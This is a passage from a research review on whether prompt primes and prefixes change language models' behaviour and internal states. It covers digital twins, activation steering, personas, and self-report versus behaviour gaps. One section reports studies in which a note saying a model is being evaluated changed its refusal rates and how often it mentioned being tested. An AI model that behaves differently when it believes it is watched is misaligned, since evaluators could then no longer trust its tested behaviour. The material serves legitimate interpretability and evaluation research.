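Low statistical power was a major reason that priming research went wrong, and researchers who study models can mostly avoid it. A student walks down the corridor only once in the same state, so researchers can't measure how fast that student would have walked without the old-age words. They have to compare groups of different people, and differences between people hide small effects. A model can answer the same prompt with and without a prefix, and the first run doesn't affect the second. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80 percent power, an experiment on people needs about 390 participants in each group. An experiment on a model needs only about 80 prompts if the model's ratings with and without the prefix have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts.

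Exact replication is also possible with an openly released model, because another team can use the same weights, prefix, prompts and decoding method, and should get almost the same text. Differences between participants or experimenters then can't explain a failure to replicate. Hidden moderators could still explain a failure with a new model or a new set of prompts, but researchers can change one of these at a time to find out which matters. An independent team should write its own prompts and recruit its own raters, since running the same files again would reproduce any mistake in them.

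Researchers can read a model's state directly, whereas psychologists had to infer activation from response times, which are noisy and are themselves a kind of behaviour. Reading the state directly removes much of the measurement error that may have hidden a link in Forscher's studies, but it doesn't settle whether the direction represents kindness or something like politeness.

The failure of social priming also gives little reason to expect prefixes to fail. Priming research made the surprising claim that a cue could change people's behaviour without their being aware of its influence. Replication Index points out that visible cues can affect people in ordinary ways, for instance by suggesting what an experimenter wants. In Dai's meta-analysis, 84 percent of the effects came from visible primes. A prefix such as "respond with compassion" is an instruction, and it wouldn't be surprising if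 people became kinder just after being asked to be kind. Priming is a closer comparison for prefixes that don't mention the behaviour, such as a string of names and punctuation or a remark that the model is two months old.

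## Do primes given to language models reach beyond self-description?

Several researchers have run priming experiments on language models, and one used the same wording psychologists had used on people. The primes usually changed how a model described its feelings or personality when asked. They changed its other writing and choices less, except where the model could copy a pattern from the prime.

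### Gratitude and lack of control in 100 simulated people

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) is the closest copy of a human experiment. A digital twin is a language model instructed to answer as a particular real person, based on that person's earlier survey answers. Fan gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the profiles of 100 people, each about 2,000 words, and had it write about an event before answering questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

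In the gratitude experiment, the prime asked for a time when the person felt sincerely grateful for someone's help, and the control task asked for their morning routine. In the lack-of-control experiment, the prime asked for an incident they couldn't control, and the control task asked for one they could control. Both primes name the state they are meant to induce, so they are much less subtle than a few words associated with old age in a scrambled sentence.

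Three sets of questions followed. The manipulation check measures whether the prime induced the intended state, here by asking how grateful, thankful and appreciative the person felt. The proximal measure covers something close to that state, for which Fan used Elevation, which includes feeling moved and wanting to help others. The distal measure covers something further away, here concern for people harmed by tariffs. In the lack-of-control experiment, the three measures were the person's sense of control, their mental fatigue while recalling the event, and their desire for predictability.

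An earlier study had given the same tasks to 1,000 people and to digital twins of them run on GPT-4.1. The table shows how much each prime changed the average rating compared with the control task:

| Measure | Humans | Fan's Llama twins | GPT-4.1 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude (check) | 0.81 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Elevation (proximal) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Concern about tariffs (distal) | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
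| Loss of sense of control (check) | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Fatigue (proximal) | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Desire for predictability (distal) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

In Fan's twins, the check changed most, the proximal measure changed between half and two-thirds as much, and the distal measure hardly changed. The twins also overreacted, since their sense of control fell twice as much as the humans' did. In the humans, however, the lack-of-control prime affected the distal measure slightly more than the proximal one, so effects don't always shrink in the order researchers expect.

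The tariff result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gratitude prime had almost no room to raise the twins' concern. They already rated it at 6.49 out of 7 after writing about their morning routine.

All six measures are also self-ratings. One Elevation item measures the desire to help others, but Fan gave the twins no opportunity to help anyone. The model wrote the story and answered every question in one continuous text. By the Elevation items, that text already contained a story about gratitude and high gratitude ratings, so further high ratings were a natural continuation. Asking each set of questions in a separate run, after the same story, would have shown how much of the proximal effect came from the earlier ratings.

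### Injecting a direction instead of writing

Fan also tested whether steering could replace the writing task. He took the texts that the human participants had written (506 for gratitude and 492 for lack of control) and ran the model on them. For each experiment, he made a mean-difference direction from control writing to prime writing, using activations averaged over every token. The model then answered the same questions without writing a story, while Fan steered it along this direction in layers 16, 17 and 18 at every token. The dose here is β, the size of the injected vector, not the size of a shift that a prefix causes. These are the average ratings:

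| Condition | Gratitude | Elevation | Concern | Sense of control | Fatigue | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control writing | 3.75 | 3.12 | 6.49 | 4.53 | 2.21 | 5.38 |
| Prime writing | 4.85 | 3.70 | 6.51 | 3.90 | 2.64 | 5.50 |
| No writing, no injection | 3.85 | 3.51 | 6.07 | 4.25 | 2.65 | 5.29 |
| Injection, β = 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 6.33 | 3.14 | 3.59 | 5.28 |
| Injection, β = 2.5 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 6.25 | 2.92 | 3.73 | 5.22 |
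| Injection, β = 3.2 | 5.72 | 5.55 | 6.61 | 2.86 | 4.06 | 5.20 |
| Injection, β = 3.9 | 6.19 | 6.01 | 6.56 | 2.39 | 4.49 | 4.75 |

Larger doses moved both manipulation checks further. On gratitude, injection had the same effect as writing at a β of about 2.7 (95 percent interval 2.5 to 2.8) and a larger effect at higher doses. In the lack-of-control experiment, even the lowest dose reduced the sense of control more than writing did, so no dose Fan tested matched writing. He chose the doses after a pilot on three of the 100 personas, and he regards the 2.7 as approximate.

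An injection calibrated on the manipulation check to give the same gratitude rating as the story would still give a much higher rating on Elevation, the proximal measure. If we interpolate between the doses in the same way, Elevation at a β of 2.7 is about 4.8, more than a full point above its level after the gratitude story.

The highest dose, 3.9, also damaged the output. Only 72 of the 100 gratitude runs and 77 of the lack-of-control runs produced answers that Fan could extract, so the averages in that row cover only those runs. In the pilot, a dose of 4.5 gave one persona the maximum gratitude score and then produced unusable text.

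The injected direction may represent something other than gratitude. A simple classifier that counted words could perfectly separate the gratitude stories from the morning routines, so a direction that represented a difference in topic, such as helpful friends versus toothbrushes, would have separated them too. Fan also averaged over the tokens of the writing instructions, which differed between the two groups. He did this deliberately, because the real writing task also mixes topic, wording and emotion, but as a result the experiment can't isolate the effect of a grateful state.

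Fan injected the opposite direction at one strength (β = −2.5). This had no reliable effect in the gratitude experiment. In the lack-of-control experiment, it raised the sense of control by 0.53 and lowered the desire for predictability by 0.55, compared with no injection. The writing tasks had changed the desire for predictability by only about 0.1, so steering moved a distal measure that the prompt barely affected. This fits the earlier proof by Mishra and colleagues that steering typically puts a model into states that no prompt can produce.

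### Removing the writing task changed the scores

The condition with no writing and no injection was meant as a zero point for the doses. But its scores differed from those after the control writing, even though neither condition involved a prime or a vector. Without the writing task, elevation was 0.39 higher, about two-thirds of the gratitude prime's effect, and fatigue was 0.43 higher, as much as the lack-of-control prime raised it.

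The Fatigue result is especially odd because the questions ask how tiring it was to recall an event, and the model in this condition had not recalled one. Fan can't determine what caused the differences, because dropping the writing task also shortened the prompt, removed a question and changed the format of the answer. The control tasks may also have had effects, since remembering an incident that went according to plan could make a persona sound less tired.

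The conclusions therefore depend on the baseline. Compared with control writing, the gratitude prime raised Elevation by 0.58 and concern about tariffs by 0.02. Compared with no writing, it raised Elevation by only 0.19, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and concern by 0.45. A researcher who used only the no-writing baseline would have reported that the prime affected concern about tariffs, the distal measure, but not Elevation, the proximal one. Control writing is the better baseline because it differs from the gratitude prime in fewer ways. The prime raised scores on the gratitude check against both baselines, by 1.10 and 0.99.

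### Small cues in tasks without self-ratings

Other experiments used shorter cues and measured something other than a self-rating. In Kumar (2026), *Lost in Translation*, the cue was one sentence: "As everyone knows, common stereotypes about social groups are true." Kumar put it before 362 short test items in English and gave them to ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Each item had one continuation that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. The score compares how probable the model found them:

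score = exp(ℓ₊) / (exp(ℓ₊) + exp(ℓ₋))

Here ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average log-probabilities per token of the two continuations. A score of 0.5 means no preference. Without a cue, the ten models averaged 0.536.

The sentence raised the average score by 0.013, and scores rose in all ten models. If the models were independent, all ten would move in the same direction by chance about once in 500 tries. They were tested on the same items, so chance agreement is more likely than that. A French version raised the average by 0.007, with increases in nine of the ten models. A neutral sentence and one that called the stereotypes false each changed the scores by less than 0.003, so mentioning stereotypes was not enough to produce the effect.

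The effect is probably real but very small. For comparison, rewording the English items without changing their meaning typically moved a model's average by about 0.008. Kumar's significance test detected the English shift in only four models, but the test was not very sensitive and detected just 19 percent of the artificial shifts of 0.02 that Kumar added to the data.

*Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) reports larger changes from a stranger cue. Earlier research had found that training a model on numbers with sinister associations could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Abram put such numbers in the prompt instead. The prompt gave five examples of someone being asked to think of a number and answering, then asked the model to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Abram tested ten conditions, including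 lucky numbers, random numbers, codes used by white supremacists, nonsense strings and no examples, with 100 runs per condition on three Claude models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose much the same mix of scientists, artists and activists every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more dictators, criminals and other dark figures, and after the white supremacist codes a few of its lists contained only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted in the same direction, but a quarter to a half as much.

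This is better evidence of a wider effect than Fan's, because the model is writing a guest list rather than rating itself. But Sonnet's lists also became darker after random numbers and even after lucky ones, so some of the change must come from the odd format of the prompt. The effect of the numbers' meaning is only the difference between the lists that followed sinister numbers and those that followed random ones. Abram mostly compares each set with the prompt that had no examples, which combines the two effects. After the nonsense strings, Sonnet replied with more nonsense in about 40 percent of runs, which is a reasonable way to continue a prompt containing five examples of nonsense answers.

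Abram argues that Haiku was immune because it lacks rich cultural associations. That is possible, but he did not examine the models' activations, and three models from one company are too few to show that the effect varies with capability. Haiku might instead know what the numbers mean but be less influenced by irrelevant examples.

### A note about being tested

A note telling the model that it is being tested has a more obvious connection to behaviour. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, studied such notes in three experiments with 32,170 runs in total. The full note stated in three clauses that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review the answers, and that they would compare them with the model's behaviour in ordinary use. In the last experiment, Jonnalagadda gave six models each clause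 separately, the full note, or neutral text, and counted how often they refused requests.

None of the 18 single-clause tests (three clauses on six models) was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The full note raised refusals by 5.4 percentage points in qwen3-235B and lowered them by 6.7 points in Claude Opus 4.7. The other four models showed no detectable change.

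Each clause may still have had a small effect on its own. The interval for qwen3's 5.4-point increase ran from 1.4 to 9.4, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. If the three clauses contributed equally, each would add 1.8 points, too little for a test of that precision to detect. For both models that responded, the three separate effects added up to roughly the effect of the full note. The project's summary, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, describes this as compatible with simple addition but not proof of it.

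The note changed how often the models wrote about being tested far more than it changed how often they refused. In its written reasoning, qwen3 mentioned being evaluated 13 times as often as usual with only the clause about an evaluation, and 22 times as often with the full note. Opus mentioned it about four times as often with the full note, but no more than usual with any single clause. Both models referred to the test more, but one refused more and the other refused less, so a reader could not have predicted the direction of the change from the reasoning alone.

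A first analysis suggested that these mentions explained qwen3's behaviour, because its refusal rate rose by 22 percentage points more on prompts where the note made it mention the evaluation than on other prompts. Jonnalagadda preregistered a repeat with new prompts and a larger sample, and the difference was −1.7 points (interval −17.5 to 13.9). A moderate link is still possible, but the original estimate was probably mostly due to chance, as in many of the priming studies on people.

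### Sentence structure is easier to prime

Models respond more strongly when the prime is a grammatical pattern. English has two common ways to describe giving, the prepositional object ("The woman gave the book to the man") and the double object ("The woman gave the man the book"). In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven base models a sentence with one of these structures, then an unrelated opening to complete, such as "The student sent the". They counted how often the completion had the same structure as the prime.

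They report the change as Cohen's h, an effect size for the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

An h of 0.5 would take a structure from 20 percent of completions to about 43 percent. The ranges across the seven models were:

| Prime | Compared with no prime | Compared with a sentence not about giving | Compared with the other structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional object | 0.38 to 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.56 | 0.09 to 0.26 |
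| Double object | 0.15 to 0.47 | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

The effects of about 0.4 to 0.6 apply only to the prepositional object and the two easier comparisons. Any sentence about giving makes the model more likely to write about someone receiving something, whichever structure it uses. Comparing the two structures with each other removes most of that influence, and the effect falls to an average of about 0.18.

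This is still far larger than the effect of Kumar's sentence, which raised the score from 0.536 to 0.549, an h of about 0.03 if we treat the score as a proportion. The full evaluation note comes closer, with a rise of 5.4 percentage points, which is an h of 0.11 to 0.13 if the model started out refusing between 20 and 50 percent of requests. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that the strictest test of structural priming gives an effect only moderately larger than that of the evaluation note.

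Structural priming shows, without relying on self-ratings, that a prime can change what a model writes. But the outcome closely resembles the prime, because the model repeats a pattern that is still in its prompt. Completions that copied the structure also shared more words with the prime. Pucci and colleagues found stronger effects when the new sentence reused a person from the prime, especially for the double object, where this raised h by a further 0.27 to 0.47. It is harder for a prefix about kindness to change how the model handles a parking dispute, since the reply can't simply repeat the prefix.

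### Personas that change answers but not actions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether persona prompts, which tell a model what kind of character to be, change its behaviour as well as its questionnaire answers. They gave 12 models either an ordinary prompt or one describing an agreeable character, then measured agreeableness with a standard personality questionnaire. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, showed it a user's conflicting opinion, and checked whether it changed its answer. In a second experiment, they described a self-controlled character and measured risk-taking with a card game in which each card turned over could bring a gain or a loss.

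They then used logistic regression to see how well each measure revealed whether the model had received the persona:

| Persona | Coefficient for the matching questionnaire trait | Coefficient for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-controlled | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The ranges cover three ways of writing the persona. With a coefficient of 4, a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait score multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by about 55. With a coefficient of 0.32, the same increase multiplies them by 1.4. The persona was therefore easy to detect from the questionnaire but barely detectable from the model's behaviour.

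The contrast depends partly on which behaviours Han and colleagues chose. An agreeable person may be warm and patient without changing their mind about a moral dilemma. In people, the correlation between a broad personality trait and one specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. At that rate, a persona that raised agreeableness by two standard deviations would raise sycophancy by 0.4 standard deviations, which would give a coefficient of about 0.4. The observed effects are smaller than that, but the gap is narrower than the comparison with the questionnaire suggests.

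One response is to write questions that fit language models better. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and compared 25 models' answers with ratings of text the models had written. The average correlation between the questionnaire and human ratings was 0.09, although the human raters and a panel of language model judges agreed fairly well (0.51). The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40. For caution it was −0.14, even though human raters measured that trait most reliably.

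Contreras also found that, on a trait he calls responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings of their text but only at 0.18 with human ratings. Researchers who relied on the language-model judges alone would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched questions to behaviour more closely by turning each questionnaire statement into a scenario where the model had to choose what to do. Across 25 models and four traits, the self-ratings still predicted the choices poorly.

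These comparisons are between models, so they don't show what happens when a prompt changes one model. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, varied the settings and prompts within each of 11 models. They asked about the exact behaviour they were going to test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was 0.40, about the same as between people's intentions and actions. That average excludes a test of implicit bias, where the correlation was strongly negative, and across all four tasks it was 0.25. Answers to a general personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour.

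Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two set-ups (correlation 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). So the questionnaire had itself acted as a prefix, and removing it from the conversation changed what the models did. The manipulation check in Fan's experiment may have had a similar effect, because the answers to it were still in the text when the model reached the other measures.

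Giving the models one of 30 detailed personas made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but mostly didn't restore the link between those descriptions and behaviour. No model that had lost the link regained it. The correlation rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty.

Given a persona, a model must infer how that character would act in a card game or a moral dilemma. An instruction that names the behaviour leaves less to infer, and the handwritten instructions that Saini and colleagues tested did change their models' choices. "Respond with compassion" is closer to those instructions than to a personality description, so the weak effects of personas are a better guide to prefixes that only suggest a character or a mood than to prefixes like this one.

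## Is the internal shift what causes the change in behaviour?

A prefix such as "respond with compassion" can move a model's state along a kindness direction and also make its reply kinder, without the first change causing the second. Researchers can test for causation by steering, where they move the state along the direction without changing the text and see whether the behaviour changes. Many such experiments have changed behaviour, and the best are well controlled. But steering and prompting put a model into different states, so a successful steering experiment is only partial evidence that a prefix changes behaviour through the same shift.

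### Why a readable direction may do nothing

In June 2026, Padia compared reading with steering at layers 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48 of OLMo-3-32B. The directions from all five layers separated the held-out pairs perfectly. He then added the directions to the model's activations while it generated text, at strengths set as multiples of the typical activation length at each layer.

Steering worked cleanly only at layer 24, at strengths of about 0.5 to 1. At layer 32, moderate steering worked, but stronger steering reversed the effect or made the output unstable. Steering at layers 40 and 48 did almost nothing. Probe accuracy gave no reason to choose layer 24 over layer 48. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found a milder mismatch between probing and steering in another model, Gemma-3-27B. Probes for the model's preferences generalised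 best at layer 32, but steering had its largest effect at an earlier layer.

Information can remain in the residual stream after the model has stopped using it, because each layer adds to the stream and need not erase what earlier layers wrote. Suppose the state is (2,2,1), where the first number represents kindness and every later layer uses only the difference between the second and third. A probe can still read the first number, but changing it from 2 to 7 has no effect on the reply because the difference is still 1.

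Changing the kindness reading at layer 40 may also be too late to affect behaviour, because the model may already have turned kindness into something more specific, such as higher probabilities for certain words. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain) found a similar sequence for personas. Early MLP layers turned the words of a persona into richer representations, which attention in the middle layers then used to shape the answer. If values follow a similar path, a change after the middle layers would come too late.

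Steering at layer 24 also worked better towards kindness than away from it. When Padia subtracted d, the model often drifted back to considerate text or broke down, and seldom became clearly callous. So d doesn't behave like a simple scale from cruelty to kindness. Perhaps removing kindness mostly leaves indifference, which can take many forms. Padia suspects that the asymmetry comes from the text the model learned from, but he isn't confident. He reported these results before he had finished collecting blind human ratings of the steered text, so the results are better evidence about which layers respond to steering than about how much kinder the text became.

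The steering was also far stronger than the effect of any prefix. Without a prefix, the state is almost perpendicular to d, so adding d at 0.5 to 1 times the activation's length raises the cosine to between about 0.45 and 0.71. The leading string raised it to only 0.114. Steering would need a strength of about 0.11 to match that string and about 0.04 to match the best readable instruction. Padia's results don't show whether steering this weak would change the text.

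### Changing the state while the words stay the same

Steering usually changes what a model writes, and the model then reads its own words as it continues. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of the internal state from the effect of those words. They made a direction for valence, which is how good or bad an emotional state is, from the mean difference between 224 passages about positive states, such as relief and serenity, and 224 about negative ones, such as dread and frustration. They also removed the ten directions along which a set of neutral passages varied most.

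In each session, a model encounters two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". On six turns for each zone, it reads that it is now there and writes a few sentences about its experience. The researchers steer the model along the valence direction during the turns about one zone and switch steering off for the other. Finally, with steering off, they ask which zone the model would like to continue in. They measure the preference as a margin:

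m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

Steering can affect this choice through the text the model writes and through its saved computations. OLMo-2-32B described a negatively steered zone as "downright terrifying", which would give any reader a reason to prefer the other zone. Separately, when a model processes a token, attention in each layer saves two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value, in the KV cache. The model uses these lists when it processes later tokens, so the cache can carry traces of steering after the steering has stopped.

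To isolate the effect of the text, Berg and Kaiser had the model reread the finished transcript without steering, which produced a new cache for the same words. The model still tended to prefer the zone with the more positive descriptions, so the words alone had an effect. The preference was usually stronger with the original cache, so the hidden state also contributed.

A weakness of this comparison is that the model wrote the text while being steered, so it might simply favour a zone whose cheerful description matches a cheerful hidden state. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a second experiment in which the model wrote all twelve passages without steering. They then had it reread them all, steering it only during the passages about one zone. The words were identical in every condition, but steering the hidden state still shifted the model's choice by about as much as before.

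In one session, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 after positive steering. Since the margin is a difference in logarithms, the odds in favour of the steered zone rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1, or from 86 to 97 percent in probability. The model chose the same zone both times, so a researcher who recorded only its choices would have seen no effect.

The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would have had this effect. In OLMo-2-32B, steering along 24 random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Berg and Kaiser also tried directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, which had smaller effects than valence in the five models where the main result held. The effect reversed when they asked which zone the model would avoid, so positive steering did not simply make the zone's name a more likely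 answer to any question.

Those five models were OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B, and Gemma's answers tended to become less favourable to a zone after any kind of steering. On a combined score from the "continue" and "avoid" questions, valence beat all 24 random directions in all seven models, but in Qwen3-32B this came entirely from the "avoid" question.

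The effect also persisted at low strengths. Full strength for OLMo-2-32B was 0.30 times the typical length of an activation, and Berg and Kaiser still detected an effect at a thirty-second of that, or about 0.01. This is less than the 0.04 that would match the Arena's best readable instruction. The comparison is rough because the models and directions differ and the steering covered many tokens. But it suggests that a shift small enough for a prefix to plausibly cause can still influence behaviour.

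Steering could affect the model's choice without the model treating the state as its own. When the passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering's effect on the model's own choice was 0.99 to 1.08 times its original size in three models. Steering also changed the model's predictions about the choices of Sam, who had visited neither zone. It apparently made the zone itself seem better or worse, much as a favourable description would.

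Choosing between two meaningless names is a very artificial behaviour. In another test, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool that would remove the steering. It used the tool on about 35 percent of turns under full negative steering and about 7 percent when steered in random directions. Using the tool is closer to an action with consequences, but the model had already seen text it wrote under steering, so that text could have led it to use the tool, rather than the internal shift itself.

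The hidden state's effect on the choice depended heavily on training. Berg and Kaiser tested OLMo-2-32B at four stages and found almost no effect in the base model, the earliest stage. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to train a model to favour the better one. The valence direction hardly changed during training, with a cosine above 0.995 between any two stages. The researchers could read it as well in the base model as in the finished one, even though it had almost no effect on the base model's choices.

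The base version of OLMo-2-32B was probably poor at answering the question, since it also made little use of the visible descriptions, even though they described some zones as frightening. Its result therefore may not count against the scores from the Arena, which also uses a base model. Padia's steering did change a base model's output when the model only had to continue a text.

### Swapping states between two prompts

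Berg and Kaiser took their direction from stories about moods. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied the changes that prompts themselves cause. Suppose prompt A asks whether there are people in an image and prompt B asks how many there are. The researchers run a model with each prompt on the same set of images and record the activation at the last token of the input. They then look for one rule that turns the A activations into the B activations for every image. The simplest rule is a translation, which adds the same vector each time:

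f(h) = h + (mean of B activations − mean of A activations)

This is ordinary mean-difference steering, with a vector that comes from two real prompts. More flexible rules can also rotate and stretch the activations. An affine rule is more general still and makes each new number a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. To test a rule, the researchers run the model with prompt A on a new image, replace the activation at one layer with the version the rule produces, and let the model continue. For comparison, they also insert the real activation from prompt B.

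They did this with three language models, three models that also accept images, and six datasets. Translation accounted for the largest share of the change in activations. It also changed behaviour substantially, though more flexible rules came closer to the behaviour that prompt B produced. The amount of behaviour that translation recovered varied with the layer, the model and the first prompt, so no single percentage describes it. These examples, from seven images and layer 22 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, show how much the first prompt matters:

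| Real activation from the counting prompt | Translation from "Are there people in this image?" | Translation from "What is 2+2?" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | no | 2 |
| 0 | no | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the first prompt asked whether there were people, translation gave the same answer as the real activation for four of the seven images, and its answer of "no" for the two empty images was nearly right. An affine rule matched all seven. When the first prompt was a sum, translation gave the answer 2 for six images. The added vector had stopped the model from answering the sum but hadn't made its answer depend on the image. The one correct 4 could also be left over from the sum. Translation worked less well in Qwen3-VL-8B. In all five examples that Cheng and Kriegeskorte show, the model still answered that there were people in the image, whereas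 an affine rule made it give a number.

A translation adds the same vector for every image, so it can't supply the number of people in the image. The activation must already contain that information in a form that later layers can use. An activation shift is even simpler, because it records movement along a single direction. Such a shift could carry much of a prefix's effect if the prefix works by making every reply a little warmer in tone, but probably less if it works by making the model figure out what would be considerate in each situation.

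Translation was the largest part of the movement, but Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that the smaller remaining parts influenced behaviour more than their size would suggest. A prefix could therefore cause a small activation shift and still change the reply a great deal by moving the state in other ways.

The experiment shows that the state at one token can carry much of a prompt's effect, which is more direct evidence about prompts than ordinary steering provides. But the researchers replaced the whole activation rather than isolating a single direction. Most of the answers were also short, and the last token before a short answer largely determines it. In a long reply, the model can keep attending to the original prompt.

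### Directions for preferences and values

The evidence that a direction in a model's internal state causes a behaviour is stronger if the direction tracks how prompts change that behaviour and steering along it changes the behaviour too. Gilg and colleagues found both for preferences between tasks. They trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. Steering along the resulting preference vector changed the model's choices. The vector also still predicted choices after prompts had changed what the model preferred, even for an evil persona whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the normal assistant's.

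In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers then added the vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from the tokens describing the other. As the steering coefficient increased from −0.06 to 0.06, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

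Gemma-3-27B is also one of the two models in which hidden valence had no robust effect, so steering can fail with one direction and task and succeed with another in the same model. The method also matters. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the preference probes, described only a weak, though statistically significant, steering effect in Gemma. A weak result is therefore poor evidence that the direction doesn't affect a model's behaviour, because the researchers may have applied it in the wrong place or way.

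Steering with the preference vector also had asymmetric effects. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, pushing its value down could control the choice completely, but pushing it up had only a small effect. In Padia's experiment the positive direction worked better, so the asymmetry he found is probably not a general feature of steering. It may depend on the behaviour or on how the model behaves without steering.

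*The Assistant Axis* describes similar evidence for a direction that represents how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant role. Movement away from that role predicted "persona drift", in which models start to behave in harmful or bizarre ways. Steering towards the assistant made behaviour more helpful and harmless, and steering away made models more likely to identify as something else. A useful score for prefixes would have to predict changes that arise without steering, as the position along this direction did.

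In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values more like the Arena's, including equality, cooperation and courage, in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Although trained only on abstract discussions of each value, the probes also detected it in stories about events and in the reasoning behind decisions. Steering along the same directions changed the models' judgements about whether an event involved a value and their choices between two courses of action, such as searching for treasure or going home safely.

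Steering did not change whether the models classified an abstract passage as being about a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. They also point out that the models' answers on these passages were already nearly certain and that I-don't-know cases were rare, which alone could explain the result. If steering adds 1 to the log odds, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.996. The researchers had removed near-certain cases from the other two tests, so steering had more room to change the answers there. A prefix's shift might likewise change a close decision but make no visible difference to a reply that was already almost certain.

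### How steered states differ from prompted ones

The main theoretical reason for caution is a proof by Mishra and colleagues that steering almost surely leads to states no prompt can reach. They also searched for matching prompts in three small models. Their program tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches the target, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but when given steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

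The researchers then accepted the closest token at each position, even if it didn't match. In most cases this returned the original prompt, and the model responded to it as if there had been no steering. So the steering had not moved the activations towards those of some other prompt. The search assumed that a matching prompt would be as long as the original, so it could have missed a longer one, such as the original with a prefix.

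The theorem alone is less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns only exact matches and applies even to random vectors far too small to change any reply. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the important question of how close prompts can get in the respects that affect behaviour.

In another test, which is harder to dismiss, they put up to 64 examples of steered behaviour in a prompt and compared the model's activations with those it had under steering. With 32 or more examples, the model began to behave as it did under steering, but its activations had moved further away from the steered ones. The same change in behaviour can therefore come from different internal changes. Even if steering along d makes replies kinder, a prefix may make them kinder through a different internal change.

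A prefix could also change which direction represents a trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on its persona. These differences went along with changes in how well probes worked and how steering affected behaviour. Suppose a researcher measures kindness along (1,0,0), but a persona prefix changes the model's kindness direction to (0.6,0.8,0). If the state then moves one unit along the new direction, the researcher measures a shift of only 0.6. If it instead moves one unit along (0,1,0), kindness increases by 0.8, but the researcher measures no change.

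This seems to conflict with the finding that different personas largely share one preference vector, but the two could both hold if a model uses one representation for how much it favours a task and several for what assertive behaviour involves. We can't tell from either result which pattern kindness follows. The risk is smallest for a short instruction that leaves the model in its usual role, and larger for a prefix that gives it a new character.

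There is also direct evidence that an instruction can shift a model's internal state without changing the text it writes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured the cosine similarity between the models' activations and a direction for that word. In all the models, the similarity rose above the level for other unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it returned to that level by the final layer, so the thought had effectively no influence on what the model wrote.

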